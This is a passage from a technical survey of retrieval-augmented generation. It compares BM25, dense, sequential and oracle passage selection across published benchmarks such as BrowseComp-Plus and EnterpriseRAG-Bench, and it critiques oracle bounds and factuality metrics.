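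| Passages supplied | Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions, Qwen3 32B | MS MARCO, Llama 3.1 8B | MS MARCO, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 34.5% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Top 20 search results | 58.1% | 64.1% | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| Annotated gold passages | 70.5% | 73.6% | 60.3% | 70.7% |
| Passages useful to this model | 80.3% | 82.2% | 67.6% | 75.5% |

Part of the last row's lead comes from the selection method. Zhang and colleagues picked passages by checking whether the model answered correctly with them, then tested the model on the same questions. With more than 20 passages to try for each question, some will lead to the right answer by luck.

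Only about half of the gold passages in these two datasets were useful to a given model. This is partly by definition, because no passage can be useful for a question that the model already answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues also found that models predicted the wording of useful gold passages more easily than that of other gold passages, so readability may matter too. Each model did best with its own useful passages, usually second best with the gold passages, and worst with passages chosen for another model.

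Their method tests passages one at a time. If an answer to the Lind query must have all three facts to count as correct, no single passage is useful, and the oracle would return nothing. So they compared useful passages with gold ones only on questions that a single passage can answer.

### Splitting the error in two

With either of the first two oracles, an evaluator can run the same generator twice, once with the system's passages and once with the oracle's. If A stands for accuracy, the system's total error splits into two parts:

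$$1 - A_{\text{system}} = (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{system}}) + (1 - A_{\text{oracle}})$$

Oracle selection removes part of the generator's error. The rest remains because the generator misreads the passages, reasons badly or is scored against a faulty reference answer.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests research agents on hard questions. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of them correctly when it searched with BM25 and 93.49% when it received all the documents labelled as evidence. Search therefore accounted for 78.91 of the 85.42 points of error. Annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer the questions GPT-4.1 still missed, so the remaining 6.51 points came from its reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, answered 83.25% correctly with the same evidence. In 50 cases it failed because the documents were too long for its input.

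Perfect passages can leave more errors where the reasoning is harder. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) tests search over company records, and no model in it reached perfect accuracy even when given only the evidence for each question.

Evaluators can divide the search error further by using oracles in stages. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) first restricts the search to the right company filing and then to the right pages within it. The gain from the first step measures the loss from searching the wrong filings, and the gain from the second measures the loss from picking the wrong pages.

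A longer text needs a separate split for each kind of error. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write cited briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from the title and abstract of a published paper, and the gold sources were the works that paper cited. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the model received.

| Text shown per source | Supported claims, retrieved sources | Supported claims, gold sources | Gold sources cited, retrieved sources | Gold sources cited, gold sources |
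|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 characters | 44.6% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 58.1% | 58.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% |

"Supported claims" is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, according to an automatic checker. Gold sources raised only coverage, by about 20 points, and longer extracts raised only the share of supported claims. The gain from longer extracts also appeared with a second checker, though there gold and retrieved sources matched only approximately at 1,500 characters. The coverage figures are somewhat strict, because a paper that the original authors did not cite may support a claim equally well.

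### An early test in conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to compare retrieved with gold passages for free text. It used Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia. For each reply, the dataset records the passage that person used, which is the gold passage. Knowledge F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and this passage. The model was BART-Large, the generator in the first RAG system.

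| Passages supplied | Knowledge F1, Wizard of Wikipedia | Knowledge F1, film conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 6.6 |
| Five retrieved passages | 26.0 | 8.2 |
| The gold passage | 61.2 | 8.6 |
| (The human reply itself) | 35.9 | 5.2 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, retrieval achieved about a fifth of the gain that the gold passage gave. This gap may overstate how much better retrieval could help, because knowledge F1 rewards copying from the gold passage. With that passage, the model scored 61.2, far above the human score of 35.9, so it was repeating much more of the passage than a person would. In the film conversations, where people drew little on their passage, the model scored only slightly higher with the gold passage than with retrieved ones.

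Shuster and colleagues also had people check 100 replies from each of several systems for false statements, but not from the system given gold passages. Without retrieval, 68.2% of replies contained a false statement. With five retrieved passages, the best system reduced this to 7.9%. Imperfect retrieval therefore prevented most of the false statements, although the knowledge F1 scores suggest that it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

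### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, examined questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. They split 609 articles into 6,296 passages and searched these with a dense retriever from OpenAI. The ten highest-ranked passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. Among questions that required inference across articles, the ten passages contained every needed fact for only 8%.

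Much of this gap arises because the search must find every fact a question combines. In a sample of 50 questions, it found about half of the individual facts. If each of three facts has an independent 50% chance of being found, a search finds at least one of them 88% of the time and all three 13% of the time. A retriever can therefore score well on the measure used to compare DPR with BM25, which requires only one passage with the answer, and still fail on most questions that combine facts.

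Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer the 50 sample questions and cite their evidence. In the oracle condition, each model received the full text of every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 other articles.

| Model | Correct, ten retrieved passages | Correct, 200 retrieved passages | Correct, gold articles guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
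| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

Guaranteeing that the relevant articles were included raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points compared with using ten retrieved passages. With only 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, so the exact differences are uncertain. But three open-weight models also improved on 200 questions, by 13, 20 and 36 points.

The retriever also had to search all 609 articles and returned fragments, while the oracle condition supplied whole articles, consisting of the gold articles and 20 others. With 200 passages, the retriever found every needed fact for 90% of the questions, yet all three models still scored 8 to 12 points lower than with the full articles. The facts missing for the other 10% of questions could account for most or all of that gap, so the comparison does not show whether whole articles are easier to use than fragments. In a second test, on questions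 about scientific papers, both conditions drew on the same 11 papers for each question. Models scored 5 to 13 points higher on answerable questions with the full papers than with the best set of three retrieved paragraphs.

A model can answer a question correctly even when the search misses some of the facts annotated as necessary. The search found all of these facts for 28% of the sample questions, but GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. GPT-5 may have known or guessed some answers, and some questions may not need every annotated fact.

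The title's claim that reading is not the bottleneck holds only for the answers themselves. When an answer also had to cite every line of annotated evidence, scores with guaranteed articles fell to 28% for GPT-5, 28% for Gemini and 8% for Claude, compared with 26%, 14% and 22% with ten retrieved passages. By this measure, the guaranteed articles barely helped GPT-5 and lowered Claude's score, probably because a model has far more lines to choose from in full articles.

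### True statements that nobody asked for

Even ideal passages do little to stop a generator from adding things it learned in training. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) built 1,024 questions from physics, biology and history textbooks, each asking for one kind of explanation. A question might ask for the economic causes of Rome's fall, so military and political explanations would be true but unwanted. In the oracle condition, the model received only facts that belonged to the requested explanation.

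This raised faithfulness by an average of 46.5% compared with answers written without passages. The next table shows how closely the answers followed the request. Precision is the share of the answer's explanations that the user had requested, and recall is the share of the requested explanations that the answer included.

| Model | Precision, no passages | Precision, oracle | Recall, no passages | Recall, oracle |
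|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 48.8% | 68.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 47.0% | 68.0% | 77.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 38.5% | 46.2% | 65.1% | 73.6% |

A question had 5.24 possible explanations on average, of which 2.16 fitted the request, so an answer that gave every possible explanation would have a precision of about 41%. The oracle answers were only slightly more selective. Explicitly telling GPT-5 what to leave out raised its precision by another 3.5 points, but the same instruction lowered precision for the other three models.

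With real retrieval, only 43.5% of BM25's passages and 47.4% of a dense retriever's fitted the requested explanation. The three models tested with these passages had lower precision than with no passages. A language model judged all these answers, and 82.7% of its individual decisions about which explanations an answer contained matched people's. It counted a true statement as unfaithful if it came from another explanation, but the gain in faithfulness largely held when Kim and Kim rescored four models against a wider set of facts.

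### Why an oracle is not a ceiling

An oracle's score comes from an actual set of passages, so the best possible set must score at least as high. The oracle's score is therefore a lower bound on what perfect selection would achieve, although researchers often call it an upper bound. To be certain of finding the best set, we would have to run the generator on every combination, which is feasible for the twenty sets of Lind passages but not for a pool of 100.

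An overlap oracle can miss good passages because of their wording. Suppose the reference had been "A native of Tromsø, Lind worked at the Harbour Institute and was the wife of architect Tomas Reyes." This version states the same three facts, but P6 now shares no word pair with it. P2 and P4 share two pairs each and P3 shares one, so the oracle picks those three and omits the birthplace. Keyword search has the same vocabulary mismatch, but between the passages and the query rather than the reference.

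An oracle can also choose repetitive passages if it scores each one separately. If P3 read "Lind married the architect Tomas Reyes in Porto in 1994", it would share six pairs with the original reference and displace P6. An oracle that scored whole sets would keep P6, because P2, P4 and P6 contain 16 of the 19 pairs, while P2, P4 and the reworded P3 contain 12.

A single reference is a particular problem for texts that can take many good forms. In *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, Hua and Wang (2018) trained a system to argue against opinions posted on Reddit, using evidence from Wikipedia. The ordinary system searched with words from the post, while the oracle used words from people's actual replies. The evaluation then compared the output with those same replies.

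| Measure | Retrieved evidence | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 24.52 | 17.80 |
| METEOR | 11.27 | 13.67 |

BLEU measures how much of the generated wording also occurs in the human reply. METEOR also measures how much of the human reply the output covers, and it accepts synonyms. The oracle did worse than ordinary retrieval on BLEU and better on METEOR. Hua and Wang suggest that retrieved evidence raised BLEU by leading to more of the generic phrases common in human arguments. The system was weak. Judges rated its arguments 1.6 out of 5 for informativeness when it used retrieved evidence, so neither BLEU nor METEOR is much of a guide to factual accuracy here. The experiment does show that an oracle can score lower than ordinary retrieval on a measure that compares the text with the oracle's own reference.

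Finally, complete evidence can make the input too long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the evidence needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. They use "retrieval" to mean the model reciting the evidence from its input, not a search engine finding it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy fell even when the added text was only blank space.

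The models were small or are now old. Three commercial models of the time were mostly less affected, losing at most 7 points with 30,000 blank tokens in eleven of twelve tests. In the twelfth, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points. On a test of long inputs, GPT-4o's score rose by up to 4% when it first copied out the evidence and then answered from that shorter text.

The oracle condition in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment gave the models about 58,000 tokens per question, most of them irrelevant. They might have scored above 86%, 82% and 78% if they had received only the few sentences that contained the facts.

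## An experiment that compared four ways of choosing passages

In 2022, Brahman and colleagues used keyword, dense, sequential and oracle selection to choose from the same candidate passages, gave each selection to the same generators and measured the accuracy of the resulting text. The generators had fewer than a billion parameters and current models have surpassed them, so the scores are out of date. The differences between the selection methods are still instructive, although they have several possible explanations.

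### The task and the data

The system has to write a section about a person, place, event or other subject. It receives the subject's name, the section title, a list of wanted facts and 40 passages. The Lind query is a small version of this task. In the paper's example, the subject is Barack Obama and the section is "Family & Personal Life". The factual keys, which name the wanted facts without giving them, are birth date, birthplace, parents and spouse. Topical keys such as "hospital" and "law firm" indicate what else the text should mention.

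Brahman and colleagues built their dataset, EntDeGen, automatically from Wikipedia. The real text of each section serves as the reference. The factual keys are facts from Wikipedia's information boxes and Wikidata that software judged to match the section closely enough. The topical keys come from the section's links. For example, a link to the Kapiolani Medical Center becomes "hospital". The dataset has 267,453 training examples and 2,497 test examples, and the test references average 124 tokens.

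The passages come from WikiSum, a dataset that Liu, Saleh and colleagues assembled from Google results and the pages that Wikipedia articles cite (*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, 2018). Liu and Lapata, in *Hierarchical Transformers for Multi-Document Summarization*, found that WikiSum has an average of 525 paragraphs per article, so an earlier step must have cut the pool to 40 in most cases. Brahman and colleagues do not explain how that step worked. Their experiment compares rankers on a small pool about the right subject, so it doesn't test search through a whole collection.

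The 40 passages did not always contain all the wanted facts, so no ranker could find the missing ones. The references were also incomplete. When people checked 100 of them, 74% covered more than half of the listed facts.

### How the four rankers worked

For **tf-idf**, Brahman and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' formula, which doesn't correct for passage length. Its N is the number of paragraphs collected for a single article, so the subject's name gets little weight and a word like "spouse" gets a lot, as in the Lind example.

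The **dense** method used two small BERT encoders to produce vectors of 128 numbers. Nobody had marked gold passages, so the researchers paired each query with its reference section and trained the encoders with a contrastive loss on batches of 1,024 pairs. They used the reference encoder to encode the candidate passages. The training batches contained hardly any hard negatives, but the ranker had to choose among 40 passages that were mostly about the same subject.

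**Sequential.** This ranker used the Fusion-in-Decoder design described earlier, built on a T5 network, and had learned to reproduce the oracle's ranking.

**Oracle.** This ranker sorted the passages by ROUGE-2 recall against the reference. Liu and colleagues had used the same formula and called it "cheating".

The ten highest-ranked passages went to one of three generators, BART-Large, T5-Large or PEGASUS. All three were trained on the oracle's passages, because training on the other rankers' passages gave worse results.

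### MAFE, a measure that uses questions in both directions

The automatic measure in the experiment is MAFE (Multi-Aspect Factuality Evaluation). Like QuestEval, it uses questions in both directions, but it compares the generated text with the reference and the list of facts and their values instead of a source. Questions from the reference and the fact list test recall, and questions from the generated text test precision. Precision requires a match with only the reference or the fact list, while recall is the average of the scores for the two.

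Suppose the reference gives Lind's birthplace, her employer and her 1994 marriage to Tomas Reyes, and the generator writes "Lind was born in Tromsø and married Tomas Reyes in Porto." The question "When did Lind marry?" lowers recall, because the generated sentence gives no year. The question "Where did Lind marry?" lowers precision, because neither the reference nor the fact list mentions Porto. P3 mentions it, so the statement is true and faithful, but MAFE counts it as an error.

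A separate model compares the answers by judging whether one implies the other. "Saxophone" and "saxophonist" share no words but get the full score. "Liberal party" and "conservative party" score 0, although word overlap would give them 0.5.

To check MAFE, Brahman and colleagues had people rate 297 of BART's texts. MAFE's correlation with the ratings was 60.14, where 100 is perfect, so MAFE accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ratings. Two simpler measures came close. BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in two texts, reached 56.76, and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, reached 56.75. The raters used the same reference and fact list as MAFE, so they would have marked Porto as unsupported too.

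*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) found that measures of this kind are very bad at identifying which part of a news summary is wrong, and that writing better questions does not fix this. MAFE may still be adequate for comparing averages over thousands of texts.

### The human ratings

For the main comparison, the researchers used BART to generate a text from each ranker's passages for 100 test examples, which gave 400 texts. Three people judged each text. For precision, the judges compared every sentence of the text with the reference and the fact list and chose one of five levels, from very badly to very well supported. For recall, they checked whether the text supported each sentence of the reference and each listed fact. The table gives the averages as percentages and the share of the oracle's passages that each ranker found.

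| Ranker | Recall of the text | Precision of the text | Recall@5 against the oracle | Recall@10 against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf | 48.95 | 43.36 | 32.02 | 42.35 |
| Dense | 51.98 | 57.50 | 36.62 | 45.90 |
| Sequential | 56.76 | 58.41 | 44.67 | 52.08 |
| Oracle | 58.92 | 62.00 | – | – |

Replacing tf-idf with the dense ranker raised precision by 14.1 points and recall by 3.0. Replacing the dense ranker with the sequential one raised precision by only 0.9 points but recall by 4.8. The sequential ranker closed about four fifths of the gap between tf-idf and the oracle on both measures.

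The paper gives no margins of error for these ratings. If the scores of individual texts had a standard deviation of 25 points, each average would have a standard error of 2.5. The 14-point gain would then be too large to be chance, the 4.8-point gain would be less certain, and the 0.9-point gain would be negligible. All four rankers were tested on the same 100 examples, so the differences are somewhat more reliable than this estimate suggests.

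The precision percentages come from a five-level scale, and the raters had to mark down any statement that the reference and the fact list did not support, even if it was true. BART's precision of 58% therefore doesn't mean that 42% of its statements were false.

### The MAFE scores

MAFE covered the full test set and all three generators. Each cell gives recall and then precision:

| Passages | BART | T5 | PEGASUS |
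|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | 17.43 / 23.13 | 17.65 / 17.38 | 15.34 / 22.72 |
| Tf-idf | 17.45 / 24.02 | 17.68 / 18.35 | 14.79 / 23.72 |
| Dense | 18.55 / 26.00 | 19.00 / 19.66 | 16.40 / 24.70 |
| Sequential | 19.11 / 26.71 | 19.48 / 19.97 | 17.16 / 25.34 |
| Oracle | 20.28 / 29.32 | 20.99 / 22.01 | 18.07 / 26.73 |

The most secure result is that the four rankers come in the same order for every generator and on both measures. The split between precision and recall is less consistent. With BART, sequential selection raised precision slightly more than recall (0.71 against 0.56). With PEGASUS, the dense ranker raised recall more than precision (1.61 against 0.98). The pattern in the human ratings therefore rests on 100 examples and one generator.

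*CRUD-RAG* (2024), a set of Chinese-language tests, found the reverse when systems summarised several documents. BM25 had higher precision, and dense retrieval had slightly higher recall.

The MAFE scores also suggest that better ranking could improve the results further. By this measure, the sequential ranker closed only 59% of the gap between tf-idf and the oracle in BART's recall, and 51% of the gap in BART's precision.

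### Removing the passages

Brahman and colleagues also varied what BART received. The complete input in this table includes the sequential ranker's passages:

| Input to BART | MAFE recall | MAFE precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, no passages | 8.87 | 13.01 |
| Passages, no keys | 17.99 | 27.12 |
| Keys and passages (the complete input) | 19.11 | 26.71 |
| Keys with their values, no passages | 19.30 | 25.97 |
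| Keys with their values, and passages | 21.77 | 29.40 |

Removing the passages cut recall and precision by more than half. Having passages at all mattered more than choosing them well. Adding unranked passages raised recall by 8.6 points and precision by 10.1, while replacing those with the oracle's choices raised them by another 2.9 and 6.2. That is plausible for a pool in which most passages are about the right subject. But the paper does not state whether BART was retrained for each kind of input. If it wasn't, part of the drop without passages comes from giving BART an input unlike those in its training.

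In the last row, BART's recall was below 22 even though its input contained the value of every listed fact, so MAFE scores shouldn't be read as shares of correct facts.

### Why tf-idf did badly

Brahman and colleagues' explanation is that tf-idf finds only passages containing rare words from the query and misses passages that express the same thing differently. This vocabulary mismatch, also seen in the Lind example, surely contributed. But on its own it should reduce recall, and precision fell more than recall did. Precision may have fallen because BART had learned to write a complete section every time, and so filled the gaps with guesses when given a page like P1, which repeats the keys without answering them. The experiment did not test this.

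Tf-idf was also an unusually weak baseline here. It was hardly better than leaving the passages unranked, and with PEGASUS it had lower recall. Tf-idf made a much larger difference for Liu and colleagues, who ranked all the paragraphs collected for an article. Their generator's ROUGE-L score was 34.2 with tf-idf and 4.0 when it simply received the first 500 tokens. In EntDeGen, the step that reduced the pool to 40 may already have done the filtering that tf-idf does well.

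The dense ranker also had an advantage unrelated to matching meanings. It was trained on 267,453 pairs of queries and Wikipedia sections, so it could learn what such sections usually contain, whereas tf-idf involves no training.

A later experiment without this advantage came out the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *WIKIGENBENCH*, had GPT-3.5 write whole Wikipedia articles about recent events from five ranked passages, using dense rankers that nobody had trained for the task. They measured citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence:

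| Ranker | Citation precision |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.2% |
| DPR (dense) | 36.7% |
| GTR (dense) | 40.2% |
| BM25 | 44.1% |
| Tf-idf | 48.3% |

The query was only the name of the event, with no words like "spouse" or "employer" that a passage might paraphrase, so vocabulary mismatch was less of a problem. The metrics also differed. Citation precision measures faithfulness to the cited passage, whereas Brahman and colleagues measured agreement with a reference, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

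### Whether the order of selection made the difference

Brahman and colleagues attribute the sequential ranker's lead to its choosing each passage in the light of the earlier ones. But it differed from the dense ranker in other ways that could explain the lead:

- It had trained on the oracle's ranking of actual passages, while the dense ranker had trained on references and never saw a ranked list.
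- Its encoder processed the query and each passage together, which usually makes a ranker more accurate.
- Its decoder had access to all 40 candidates before making its first choice.

The paper's stated aim was to select passages that are both relevant and diverse, but this training did not encourage diversity because the oracle's ranking does not reward it.

Liu and Lapata's ranker shows how much the training target can achieve without sequential selection. It learned to predict the same ROUGE-2 recall from WikiSum paragraphs but scored each paragraph separately. Its first ten paragraphs had a ROUGE-L recall of 46.7 against the reference, compared with 32.4 for tf-idf, though this measures shared wording and does not directly measure accuracy. A ranker like theirs, built on the same T5 network and tested with the same generators, would have been the right comparison for the sequential ranker.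 Min and colleagues included such a control in their experiment on questions with several answers, and sequential selection had a small advantage.

The Recall@k figures can't decide this, because they measure how well each ranker reproduces the oracle's choices, and only the sequential ranker was trained to do that. For comparison, a random ranking of 40 passages would average a Recall@5 of 12.5% and a Recall@10 of 25%.

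The generators' training may also have helped the sequential ranker. The generators were trained to write from the oracle's lists, in which the passage with the most overlap comes first. A ranker that imitates those lists gives the generators input similar to what they were trained on.

### One reference for choosing and for scoring

The oracle picks the passages that share the most wording with the reference, and the raters and MAFE then compare the generated text with that same reference. If a passage gives correct facts that the Wikipedia section omits, the oracle ranks it low, and a text that includes those facts loses precision. The oracle therefore leads partly because its passages better match what Wikipedia's editors chose to include. The sequential ranker gains the same advantage through its training.

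Web pages often copy Wikipedia articles, which makes the problem worse because an oracle that looks for shared word pairs would rank a copy first. Liu and colleagues discarded any document containing more than half of the distinct words in some section of the article. Liu and Lapata later removed individual paragraphs that copied parts of the article. Brahman and colleagues don't mention such a check on their 40 passages. If copies remained, some of the gain in accuracy came from giving the generator the text it was supposed to write.

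Even with the oracle's passages, recall was 58.92 and precision was 62.00. Possible causes of the remaining shortfall include errors by the generator, facts missing from the pool, and true statements missing from the reference. The ratings don't show how much each one contributed.

### What fitted into the input

The generators accepted at most 512 tokens. Ten passages of about 60 tokens come to 600 before adding the query, so the last two usually didn't fit. Recall@10 therefore counts some passages that the generator never received, and if a ranker found the right ten but put the best ones last, those were cut. The sequential ranker's lead over the dense one was larger in the first five places (8.1 points) than in the first ten (6.2 points), so the limit probably helped it.

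A current generator could easily take all 40 passages, about 2,400 tokens, so it would not need a ranker to make them fit. It might still write better text without the irrelevant ones.

### Faithfulness

In a separate test, people rated how well each generated text agreed with the passages its generator received, on a scale from 1 to 5. T5 scored 4.17, PEGASUS 3.83 and BART 3.53. Every generator received the sequential ranker's passages, so the test does not show whether any ranker made the text more faithful.

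BART was thus the least faithful of the three, yet its MAFE precision with the same passages was 26.71, against 19.97 for T5. BART may have added details from its training text that agreed with the reference, since models are usually trained on Wikipedia. Its earlier training may also have encouraged additions. The researchers started from versions of BART and PEGASUS already trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in which Maynez and colleagues had found many statements that the articles did not support.

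## When keyword search beats semantic search, and when it loses

Published comparisons disagree about whether keyword or dense retrieval leads to more accurate answers. Dense retrieval won on four of the five datasets in the DPR tests, while *CRUD-RAG* reports a split result. In a comparison of 15 systems, covered later, BM25 alone was the weakest. Two newer tests conflict more sharply, with BM25 ahead by up to 21 points on company documents and dense retrieval ahead by up to 22 points on web pages.

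### A company collection that grew 450-fold

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy changes as a collection grows. Its documents and 500 questions come from the test described in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote all the documents, which are chat threads, e-mails, tickets, meeting transcripts and other records of an invented AI company.

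The smallest collection had 1,144 documents. Of these, 722 contained evidence for the questions, 326 were "traps" on the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision, and 99 were lures for questions with no answer. A few documents belonged to more than one group. Wang and colleagues then added other company documents in steps of about 25% until the collection reached 511,959. The questions, evidence and traps stayed the same, so any fall in accuracy came from the added documents.

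The study compared three main systems, all with the same generator, Qwen3.6-27B. BM25 and a dense retriever each supplied their five top-ranked passages of up to 1,200 tokens. The dense retriever used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters. The third system was a search agent that worked without an index. It could list folders, open files and search for an exact string, which returned up to 30 matching files.

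An answer scored zero if it conflicted with the reference answer or missed the core of the question. Otherwise its score was the percentage of required facts it contained.

| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

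BM25 led dense retrieval by 17 points in the smallest collection and 21 points in the largest, so collection size explains little of the difference between the two methods. The paper's title better fits the comparison with the agent, since the agent led until BM25 overtook it as the collection grew. Wang and colleagues also tested four systems that link documents through a graph of names or relations, and none beat BM25 at any collection size. They estimate that building one of the graphs for the full collection would take about four years on a single model server.

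The file-system agent also used a kind of keyword search, but without BM25's ranking. In the full collection, it found at least one evidence document for 39.0% of a sample of 150 questions, while BM25 did so for 71.6%. When the agent did find evidence, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25 on the questions where BM25 found some.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the agent's file tools with BM25 search. Its first search had to be the user's own question, so it began with the same five passages as plain BM25, but it could word later searches as it liked. These are the results for the 150 questions on the full collection:

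| System | Score | Evidence documents found | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 54.8 | 65.6% | 1 | 5,800 |
| Agent with file tools | 36.9 | 36.8% | 36.1 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 69.4 | 72.4% | 5.8 | 101,000 |

Ranked search raised the agent's score by 32.5 points, and an agent that could follow up raised BM25's score by 14.6 points. No agent in the study had access to dense search, so the experiment does not show that keyword search works better for agents.

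### What could explain BM25's lead

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that company questions contain exact terms, which BM25 matches, while the traps are similar in meaning to the right documents, which misleads dense retrieval. They tested part of this by rewording about 150 questions, and separately by giving the generator ten passages instead of five. They ran both tests only on the two smallest collections:

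| Change | Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 1,144 | 63.9 | 51.8 |
| Reworded questions | 2,254 | 60.1 | 49.9 |
| Ten passages | 1,144 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| Ten passages | 2,254 | 81.9 | 66.5 |

BM25 had scored 81.3 on a sample of 150 questions in their original wording and 1,144 documents. If the samples were the same, rewording the questions lowered its score by about 17 points, but it still led by 10 to 12 points.

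Sun and colleagues' own results cover the full collection and a different embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose vectors have 3,072 dimensions. Each retriever supplied ten documents to GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of correct answers for all the questions and for four of the ten types:

| Questions | Number | BM25 | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 68.8% | 51.4% |
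| Basic, with moderate word overlap | 175 | 79.4% | 50.3% |
| Roundabout wording, with little overlap | 125 | 44.8% | 32.8% |
| Only one of several similar documents is right | 30 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Documents contradict each other | 20 | 90.0% | 60.0% |

BM25 led by 29 points on the basic questions and 12 on the roundabout ones, so much of its lead probably comes from wording that the questions share with the documents. A language model wrote both types of question from a given document, much as the SQuAD annotators wrote theirs while looking at the passage. Questions from employees who had never seen the document would probably share fewer words with it, so BM25's overall lead may be smaller at a real company.

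The evidence about similar documents is mixed. Dense retrieval tied with BM25 on the 30 questions that required picking one of several similar documents, but lost by 30 points on the 20 questions about contradictions. Both groups of questions are small. Neither study removed the similar documents to see whether dense retrieval would then match BM25.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely documents in the invented collection resemble one another. The average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, the same as in real documents from their own company, Onyx, and well above the 0.69 they found for web pages. But documents from different topic groups were more alike than at Onyx, with an average similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.36. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting a language model to write realistic off-topic material.

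The small embedding model doesn't fully explain the loss either, since OpenAI's larger vectors also lost by 17 points. But OpenAI's model dates from 2024, and neither study tested one of the strongest embedding models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the public text used to train embedding models contains few project codenames, internal acronyms or support tickets. That would also apply to a real company, and dense retrievers have similar trouble with rare names.

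### Research questions about web pages

*BrowseComp-Plus* produced the opposite result. It has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages that average 5,179 words. The researchers kept each search agent the same and changed only its retriever. Every search returned five pages, and the agent received the first 512 tokens of each. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Agent | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
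|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

All the agents did better with dense retrieval, and most of them searched slightly less. GPT-5 averaged 21.7 searches per question instead of 23.2, and the share of its citations that pointed to evidence documents rose from 71.8% to 83.4%.

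The researchers also ran the retrievers without an agent, using the whole question as the query:

| Retriever | Evidence in first 5 results | In first 100 | In first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did worse than BM25 on the company documents, but on BrowseComp-Plus it found more than five times as many evidence pages as BM25 in the first 100 results. The embedding model therefore can't explain the reversal, which is most likely due to the questions. A BrowseComp-Plus question might describe a person by five characteristics without giving the person's name, the term that would help BM25 most. The query shares many common words with the evidence pages, but thousands of other long pages contain those words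 too.

An agent can partly make up for this by guessing candidates and searching for them by name. Over all its BM25 searches, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence pages, far more than BM25 found with the original question. With dense retrieval, GPT-5 found 79.0%.

The gap narrowed when the researchers added about 9.7 million educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu to the collection. The share of evidence that BM25 found in its first 100 results rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, while the share for Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, dense retrieval's lead in correct answers shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

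Adding irrelevant pages can improve a BM25 search because BM25's weights depend on the whole collection. It cannot improve a dense search, where the vectors of the original pages stay the same and new pages can only push them down the list. The researchers suggest that the extra pages gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. Average page length probably matters too. The added pages average only about 1,000 tokens, so they lower the average length in the BM25 formula. This strengthens the length correction for the original long pages and makes repeated words count for more.

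### Tuning BM25 for long pages

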